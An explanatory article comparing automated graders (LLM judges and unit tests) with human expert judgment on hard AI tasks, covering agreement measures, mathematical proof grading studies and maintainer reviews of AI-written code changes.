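# Automated graders and human judges on tasks that AI models find hard

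## What does it mean for a grader to be worse than a human judge?

Developers measure AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Automated graders do much of that scoring. Some are programs that run submitted code against a set of tests or compare an answer with a stored key. Others are model graders, language models that read the answer and return a mark. Researchers usually call these "LLM judges" (for "large language model"). A human judge is a person who scores the work, anyone from a leading specialist to a member of the public.

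Developers automate grading because expert reading is slow and expensive. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared six versions of a coaching model for dental hygiene students on 200 practice scenarios, with seven marks for each answer. Even this small project required 8,400 marks from every judge, and no dental hygiene expert had yet graded any of the answers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advises developers in its documentation to prefer many questions with slightly weaker automated grading over a few that people grade by hand. This advice depends on the automated grading being only slightly weaker, and people have to measure how much weaker it gets on tasks that models mostly fail.

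### Kinds of grader

An exact check applies a fixed rule. Unit tests run code and compare what it does with what it should do, answer matching looks for a known number or phrase, and a formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows logically. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as the strengths of exact checks. Their weakness is that they fail valid answers that take an unexpected form. In the guide's example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Proof checkers are much less prone to this sort of error, but many important tasks are hard to formalize, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out.

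A model grader with a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) can compare the work with it. It can accept a correct answer worded differently from the key, which answer matching often can't. A model grader with neither has only the question and the work, so it must judge by its own standard. Developers often show such a grader two answers and ask which is better. Model graders can also give different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next. Anthropic's engineers tell developers to check model graders against human experts, whose grading they call the gold standard.

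### Hard to do and hard to judge

Hard tasks are those on which current models seldom succeed, but they vary in how hard it is to tell whether a model has succeeded. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but can be checked quickly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts tasks like this with factual recall, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of code that may be fairly easy to write but needs a full audit to show that it has no security holes.

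Some tasks look hard only because they are flawed. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on the review of hundreds of tasks for Terminal Bench, a test of AI agents that work at the command line. Bercovich lists "verifiable" and "difficult" as separate requirements, and criticizes task writers who start with a task that models can solve and delete words from the instructions until they can't. Anthropic's engineers say that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the usual cause is a broken task. So anyone who collects hard tasks by picking those with the lowest scores will also collect a disproportionate number of badly graded ones.

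People and models also differ in which items they find hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that eight people had already rated. They estimated difficulty from how unstable each summary's ratings were, after allowing for its quality and for how strict each rater was. People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) and less about which were difficult to rate (0.28). When Cong and colleagues analysed the four marks for each summary separately (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), the correlation for difficulty fell to 0.15. Models had the most trouble with consistency, which is whether a summary stays true to its source, and people had more trouble with coherence. The models were far below the current frontier,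 but leaving out the smallest of them did not bring the human and model patterns of difficulty closer.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which the grader and the human judge reach the same verdict. Across the 13 medical studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares on this measure, agreement between model graders and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Percent agreement overstates a grader's ability when one verdict is much more common than the other, as on hard tasks, where most answers are wrong. If models get 5% of answers right, a grader that marks every answer wrong without reading it will agree with the expert 95% of the time.

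Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement two judges would reach if each assigned passes and fails at random, at their usual rates. The grader that fails everything would match the expert 95% of the time by chance, so Po equals Pe and its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. By the usual convention, which *AdversaBench* (2026) follows, values above 0.8 count as strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

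Kappa is also hard to interpret when almost everything deserves the same verdict, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower the score sharply. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed on 92.6% of them, but their kappa was 0.067. A low kappa on a hard task may therefore reflect little more than the low pass rate, and it makes no sense to compare it with a kappa from an easier set.

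For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a miss of two marks counts four times as much as a miss of one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it because exact matching treats small and large misses alike. The choice of measure can greatly change how good a grader looks. In *RECITE* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ten domain experts rated the same rewritten eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.69, within the range of the experts' agreement with one another (0.53 to 0.82). On whether the criteria were acceptable or not, which matters more to anyone who needs a pass or a fail, kappa was 0.29, with a wide spread.

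Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so a grader that gives every answer exactly one mark too few still correlates perfectly with the expert. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model graders passed a test of correlation with human marks, and only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

All these measures combine two different mistakes. A false pass occurs when a grader accepts work that a careful expert would reject, and a false fail occurs when it rejects work that the expert would accept. The false-pass rate is the share of bad answers that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good answers that it fails. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction matters with an example of two graders that looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The grader with 90%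 accuracy caught 57% of the violations, while the grader with 85% accuracy caught 76%.

### Experts as the yardstick

The rules of sudoku determine whether a solution is correct, but legal advice or a research plan can often be checked only against the judgment of competent people who have read it. In those cases, "ground truth" means the verdict of experts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling their differences. Real experts do disagree, which is a separate problem.

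A grader's agreement with an expert is also hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. If the grader reaches a kappa of 0.7 with an expert, and two experts reach only 0.7 with each other, this measure can't detect any loss from replacing one of the experts with the grader. The useful quantity is the grader gap, which is the agreement between human judges minus the agreement between the grader and human judges on the same items. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked answers to Brazilian university entrance questions and reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other. The model grader reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, so the gap was between 0.13 and 0.18.

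DeShong and colleagues note that several model graders may share a bias, so their agreement with each other is no substitute for agreement with human experts. They propose keeping a model grader only if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other, though they have not yet run that test. Even a grader that passes may do worse on items outside its validation set, the human-scored items used to measure its agreement.

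### A worked example from fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that members of the public had put to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o answered the questions and also graded its answers as correct or incorrect, using the official answers as a reference. Two of the paper's authors then rated the answers by hand. They were not legal specialists, but they had the official answers and the relevant regulations, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

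| Share of answers | Human judges: correct | Human judges: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Percent agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. The chance that both would pass an answer at random is 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447, and the chance that both would fail it is 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106. The expected chance agreement, Pe, is therefore 0.553, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The human judges' kappa is 0.88, so the grader gap is 0.14.

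Almost all of the grader's errors were false fails. It passed 0.9 of the 28.0 points of bad answers, a false-pass rate of about 3%, and failed 10.8 of the 72.0 points of good ones, a false-fail rate of 15%. It put GPT-4o's score ten points below the human figure, even though the grader was also GPT-4o. Chae and colleagues trace most of the false fails to brief official answers, because the grader tended to mark extra detail in a response as a fault. The grader for the Brazilian exam questions was slightly lenient, so the direction of error can't be assumed in advance.

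A strict grader can also turn generous when the tasks get harder. Lee and colleagues use a standard formula for the pass rate that a grader will report:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

With the fire-safety grader's error rates, a model that truly passes 72% of the time scores 62%. If the error rates stayed the same but the questions were so hard that the model truly passed only 5% of the time, the grader would report about 7%, and roughly four in ten of its passes would be false. This grader overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below about 18%, because the 3% of bad answers it wrongly passes then outnumber the good answers it wrongly fails. The false-pass rate therefore deserves the most attention on hard tasks, but the example estimates it from very few answers.

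### Ranking models and judging answers

A grader can be good enough for comparing models but useless for checking a single proof. A developer who wants to know which of three models is best needs the grader to rank them correctly, while someone who wants to know whether a particular proof is correct needs that one verdict to be right.

Suppose a grader fails 40% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones. Three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 300, 500 and 700 right. On average, the grader passes 320, 400 and 480 of their answers. This ranks the models correctly, although between 26% and 34% of the verdicts on each model are wrong. The gaps between successive models shrink from 200 to 80, a factor of 0.4, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Collot and colleagues show that, in general, a grader multiplies every true difference between models by this factor, and that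 the ranking stays correct given enough questions, as long as the factor is positive and the same for all models.

The ranking can change if the grader's error rate is not the same for all the models. Suppose the best model writes tersely, and the grader fails 60% of its good answers instead of 40%. The best model now gets 340 passes and drops below the middle model.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how much real graders can differ. It used 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. Five model graders judged the same pairs of replies without an answer key or rubric. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the voters, yet its ranking of the nine competing systems had a rank correlation of 0.89 with theirs, which means it ordered 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems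 the same way. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a rank correlation of 0.17. The low kappas partly reflect the voters, since only one user voted in each contest, and that user may not have been an expert or even careful. This noise averages out over hundreds of contests, but a grader's steady preference for one system's style does not.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two model graders ranked two models in the wrong order on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5. Both graders were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen than from Gemma. Grading more questions of the same kind would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

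## How do model graders compare with experts on hard mathematical proofs?

A proof is harder to grade than a short answer, because the grader has to decide whether each step follows instead of only checking the answer against a stored one. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested automated graders for both kinds of answer on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The short-answer grader agreed with human judges on 791 of 800 answers, and the proof grader did worse.

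A correct answer can come with a flawed proof. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and correctly concluded that it was the only solution. But o3 never ruled out functions whose graphs are not straight lines, so its proof would earn few or no marks in a competition. Formal proof checkers would catch this omission, but most proofs are written in ordinary prose. Marking them takes mathematical skill, yet Olympiad markers with an agreed scheme usually give similar scores, so proofs are a good place to look for a gap between model graders and experts.

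### Average marks and single proofs

In the proof-writing part of IMO-Bench, a set of tests by Luong and colleagues, 14 public models each attempted 60 problems, half basic and half advanced, for a total of 840 solutions. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, as at the IMO. An automated grader, ProofAutoGrader, then marked the same solutions. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines for that problem and the solution to mark. It gives 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for an incorrect proof.

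The grader's average mark for each model correlated closely with the experts' average, at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was lower, at 0.87, possibly because their proofs were of kinds less familiar to the grader.

These correlations are a poor guide to how accurately the grader marks individual proofs. Each average covers 30 problems, so many of the grader's mistakes cancel out. The public models were also easy to tell apart, because their human scores on the advanced set ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which used a different marking procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks for 90 individual proofs had a lower correlation with human marks, at 0.74.

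Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's marks with the experts' marks, class by class, on the 840 single solutions. The grader and the experts disagreed most often about whether a solution was incorrect or showed partial progress. This matters little if the user only needs a pass or a fail, because both classes are fails. Such disagreements are also bound to be common when most of the solutions are bad. The grader made more serious errors too. It tended to mark too high, sometimes missed large logical errors, and sometimes marked down correct solutions that took an unusual route. The team used expert marks for its own main results and advises others to combine the grader with human checking wherever an individual mark has to be right.

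Graders did much worse without a reference solution. The team also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs marked by experts, and tested several models on it, giving them only the problem and the proof. The models had to sort the proofs into four classes of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, chose the right class 54% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44% of the time.

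### Newer graders with a reference solution

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested newer models on the same 1,000 proofs, gave the models the reference solutions, and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. On a random sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the expert's pass or fail 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84% of the time. A grader that marked every proof as a fail would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The kappas were 0.68 for Opus and about 0.65 for Gemini.

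Two much cheaper open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did as well as Opus and Gemini within the margin of error. Quadrupling Gemini's reasoning before its verdict made no difference. Opus and Gemini ranked the proofs by quality slightly better on this sample, but a stronger grader gave no visible benefit for pass-or-fail verdicts once it had a reference solution.

Grayzel then had three cheap models mark all 1,000 proofs and tried different ways of combining their verdicts. When a proof needed two of three votes to pass, the group wrongly passed 107 proofs and wrongly failed 30. When all three had to agree, it wrongly passed 45 and wrongly failed 76. Even under the stricter rule, about one in seven of the proofs that passed should have failed.

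That figure makes the graders look worse than they were. The experts had given 32 of the 45 falsely passed proofs a 4 or a 5, marks the graders could not give because their only options were 0, 1, 6 and 7. All three graders passed only 13 proofs that the experts had marked 3 or lower. Some of the other disputes were about standards. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-mark 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, and it sided with the expert on 22 and with the graders on 18. Its reasons often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

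### University-level proofs

Course mathematics often lacks the official solutions and marking schemes that come with Olympiad problems. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers 272 problems from ten fields at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently and a third settled any disagreement. A mark of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Seven model graders then marked the same proofs.

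The table compares three of the graders with the experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, the false-pass rates and DeepSeek-V3's false-fail rate. The other figures are calculated from these.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Wrong verdicts | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 38% | 9% | 18% | 0.56 |
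| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 40% | 12% | 21% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 75% | 2% | 26% | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because the good proofs it failed nearly offset the bad ones it passed. Its individual verdicts were less accurate than GPT-5.2 Pro's. Llama 4 Maverick passed almost everything, including three-quarters of the proofs the experts failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, reportedly the best of the seven graders, passed more than a third of the bad proofs.

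The graders were most generous in combinatorics, one of the fields where the models wrote the worst proofs. Only 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs passed, and 9% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. In this field, Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 above the experts on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 above, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Graders inflate marks more where proofs are weak partly because they can't inflate a mark that is already close to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4 marked 0.15 below the experts and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept proofs that leave routine steps unstated, while the graders penalized the omissions.

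If GPT-5.2 Pro had the error rates in the table when grading a model that truly passes 9% of the time, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in combinatorics, it would report a pass rate of 43%. About four in five of those passes would be false.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether a stricter rubric would help model graders. Under their "expert" rubric, a proof needs sound logic but may skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. Their "course-specific" rubric follows undergraduate marking and penalises a proof that uses advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better instructions won't fix model graders, but these correlations don't support this, because the experts marked only by the expert rubric, and a grader that followed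 the course-specific rubric should have agreed with them less. Better evidence for the conclusion is that the marks themselves changed little between rubrics. Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, averaged 0.957 under the expert rubric and 0.926 under the course-specific one.

Two other suspected causes made little difference. Graders showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own family, with effects between −0.014 and +0.033. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

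### Proofs with planted errors

Experts sometimes miss errors too, so a test is more reliable when its makers know where the errors are. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They inserted errors that should each lose particular marks, mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems, to produce 48 solutions, some flawed and some intact. Two expert annotators agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, and their marks were within one of each other on 85% of the solutions.

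The researchers tested 20 models and model variants, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, all scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66 at best, a grader gap of 0.10. On a single reading, GPT-5 averaged 0.56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached at most 0.51 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.47, leaving gaps of between 0.2 and 0.3. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no model exceeded 0.53.

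With the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 1.4 points out of 7 too high, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than a point too high. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked about half a point too low. A likely reason for the high marks is that a solution with a planted error still looks much like the reference solution, so a grader that compares the two finds most of what it is checking for. Models' own mistakes are less well disguised, so this test may be harder on graders than ordinary marking. It also includes only six problems.

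The gap looks narrower when graders only judge whether a model-written proof is right or wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts agreed on about 90% of right-or-wrong verdicts for competition proofs. Grayzel's better graders agreed with the experts on 84% to 88% of verdicts, though the proofs were different.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The closest are Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Grayzel ran in spring 2026. The IMO-Bench grader dates from 2025, and the QEDBench graders from winter 2025–26 at the latest. Studies from early 2025, such as *Proof or Bluff?*, are now out of date, although Gonzalez and colleagues note that those studies had already found model graders overrating Olympiad proofs.

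Olympiad problems were hard for most of the models whose proofs these graders marked, but they are no longer hard for the best models. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that frontier models now win gold medals in mathematics competitions and settle open problems. Proofs at the edge of what current models can do may contain subtler errors, and they seldom come with a reference solution.

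### What the graders overlook

Luong and colleagues give an example of a false pass. The task was to prove that if four positive numbers x, y, z and t satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, then the sum of their squares is also at least xyzt. The model correctly observed that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least 8 times the fourth root of xyzt. It then wrongly concluded that 8 times the fourth root of xyzt must be at least xyzt. This is like arguing that because 10 is more than 3 and 10 is more than 7, 3 must be more than 7. The expert gave the proof 0 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader repeated the same substitution in its notes and approved it.

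Naik and colleagues found this habit in every model they examined. They describe two ways a grader can accept a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty reasoning and endorse it, as ProofAutoGrader did, or it may detect a missing justification, supply its own, and credit the proof with it. A human marker who already knows how the argument should go can make the same mistake.

Model graders also fail good solutions that take an unfamiliar approach. In another IMO-Bench example, a model solved a geometry problem by a route that appeared in neither the reference solution nor the marking guidelines. Its central lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain line segment must keep a fixed slope. The human marker saw that adding this condition immediately repaired the lemma and gave the solution 6 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader also identified the lemma as false, but it missed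 how minor the error was and gave the solution 0.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on misstated theorems from graph theory, the study of networks of points and connecting lines. Five models attempted 11 graduate-level proofs. Three people with long experience of teaching and marking graduate mathematics judged the answers, as did GPT-4o, which had the reference solutions. When the models answered directly, the human judges' kappa with one another averaged 0.68 and GPT-4o's kappa with them averaged 0.50, a grader gap of 0.18. When the models were prompted to reason step by step, the gap shrank to about 0.04 because the human judges agreed less with one another (0.61) and GPT-4o agreed more with them (0.57).

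One of the 11 problems was about even cycles, which are closed loops with an even number of connections. Two of the human judges found that four of the five models had invented or misstated a theorem about bipartite subgraphs (parts of a network whose points split into two groups, with connections only between the groups). GPT-4o also marked these answers as failing, but gave the reason as an unsuitable method. Nader and colleagues suspect that it has trouble spotting subtle definition errors in long proofs. The mislabelling did not affect the score here, but it would matter if the misstated theorem were a proof's only flaw, and it would mislead a developer using the grader's comments to decide what to fix.

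GPT-4o also had trouble with long proofs. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote an average of 7,611 words per proof, and GPT-4o passed none of its answers while the human judges passed 18%. GPT-4o was too lenient with Mistral Large 3, passing 27% of its direct answers when the human judges passed 12%. With only 11 problems, each of these differences amounts to one or two proofs, and GPT-4o is a weak grader by current standards.

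### Better grading procedures

Averaging several marks from the same model can improve a grader. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, a single reading by a small Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with the human marks on the 90 proofs, while the average of five readings had a correlation of 0.73. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation only from 0.74 to 0.77. Averaging the marks of different models raised it above 0.8, since different models make partly different mistakes.

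The same study also used a procedure that should help with unusual solutions. It groups several correct solutions by approach and has a rubric written for each group, rather than holding every proof to one reference solution. The grader first identifies which approach a proof follows and then applies the matching rubric. A proof that follows none of the known approaches will still be hard to grade.

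Naik and colleagues studied how instructions affect a model grader's accuracy. They gave the graders no reference solutions and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good proofs that a grader passes and the share of bad proofs that it fails. The six models' averages ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because the model started to reject correct proofs.

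They then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would expose specific kinds of error. One prompt tells the grader to repair the proof, then fail it if the repairs were more than trivial. This uses the grader's tendency to fill gaps as a way to find them. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. But the prompts also led to correct proofs being rejected, up to 37% of them with some prompts. So the final version runs a mixture of general and specialised prompts 12 times and passes a proof if at least 8 of the verdicts are favourable. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the frontier models.

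Ospanov and colleagues propose a more elaborate procedure called MABGrader. The model first writes the best case it can for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these cases is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the procedure converts to a scale from 0 to 1. After each rating, the procedure chooses which mark to examine next. It picks the mark g with the highest value of:

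average rating of g so far + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the number of the current round, N is how many times the model has rated g, and c sets how much weight to give to marks that it has rarely examined. The first term favours marks that look right, and the second keeps the model from dropping a mark after one unlucky rating. This is a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. The method spends most of the effort on the few marks that are still plausible.

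Ospanov and colleagues report a weighted kappa 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, an earlier procedure. The 26.4% is an average of the relative gains for four models, and the gains were very uneven:

| Model doing the grading | ProofGrader, majority of 16 readings | MABGrader | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.46 | 0.63 | 37% |
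| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 30% |

MABGrader helped the weaker graders catch up with the strongest of the four models, but it did not improve the strongest one. The highest score was 0.66 with or without it, 0.10 below that of the two experts. With MABGrader, every model's typical error was about 2 marks or more out of 7, compared with about 1 mark between the experts.

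Graders trained on more examples also depended on a reference solution and a marking scheme. The researchers generated 200 further solutions with planted errors and trained two small models on them. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.36 to 0.47 with a reference solution and marking scheme, but reached only 0.06 without them. MABGrader can't run without them, because it justifies each mark by comparing the proof with the reference. Competition organisers routinely write both, but a new theorem usually has neither.

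## Do automatic tests agree with the maintainers who review the code?

In software, the usual automated grader is a set of tests. Unlike a model grader, tests can't repeat a faulty argument and approve it, but they check only what the people who wrote them thought to check.

### How tests score a change

Programmers propose changes to an open-source project by submitting pull requests, which the project's maintainers review before deciding whether to merge them into the code. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, turns old pull requests from 12 Python projects into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the scoring. An agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a human contributor fixed it. After the agent edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old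 code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, so a failure means the agent broke something. The agent must pass every test in both sets.

The tests don't check whether the code is readable, whether it duplicates a function the project already has, or whether the agent wrote documentation and tests of its own. They also miss code that breaks in parts of the project that no test covers. Maintainers care about these things because they have to keep changing the code afterwards. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code. The code became more repetitive in about 90% of runs, which can happen even when every test passes.

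### Working code that was not ready to merge

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published a *Research Update* comparing test results with a manual review. It used 18 real issues from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis, which had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

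METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of problem that the reviewers looked for:

| Problem | Among 4 attempts that passed the tests | Among 11 attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
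| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other code quality problems | 2 | 7 |

Two of the failed attempts were at tasks that needed no documentation. Problems other than those with core functionality were about as common in the attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed.

One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text and treats an emoji made of several symbols as a single character. The agent's function passed the tests, and the reviewers judged that it did the same thing as the human-written one. But the agent had written its own code for something an existing function did, added redundant checks, and had not written adequate tests or documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes. For the four attempts that passed the tests,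 the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. Both projects are mature and have stricter documentation and style standards than many others. The researchers also chose issues with good tests and used a simple agent with a single model.

### What maintainers accepted

METR ran a larger study in March 2026, in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened for flaws. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

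Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The main analysis assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed. To check this assumption, the maintainers also reviewed the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, and they accepted a failed change for only one of those tasks.

### Correcting for inconsistent maintainers

Maintainers sometimes reject good work that a different reviewer might have accepted. To measure this, the researchers also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

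METR uses this 68% as the baseline for a perfect score:

corrected merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a corrected rate of 50%. Across the five models, the test pass rate was on average 34.9 points higher than the raw merge rate and 24.2 points higher than the corrected rate. These differences imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after correction.

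The maintainers accepted about 40% of the changes that passed the tests, or about 58% after the correction. METR says roughly half of these changes fail review even after the correction, though the averages imply about 42%. The August result is consistent with these figures, since maintainers who accept 40% of the changes that pass the tests would reject four in a row about 13% of the time.

The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI-written changes as often as human-written ones and never accept a bad change. If they accepted one in ten bad changes, the corrected share would drop from 58% to about 51%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse than they were.

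The baseline is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which puts the corrected gap between 16 and 30 points. The published error bars leave out this uncertainty, but the tests overstate the agents' success at either end of the range.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. They rejected some changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the reported problem even though they passed the tests. Changes from the newer Claude models were mostly rejected less often for serious faults, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

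This difference affects how the models compare. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
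| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the tests but behind it in the maintainers' reviews. The individual estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are short, so the order of models with similar time horizons is uncertain. The size of the overall difference between the tests and the maintainers is better established.

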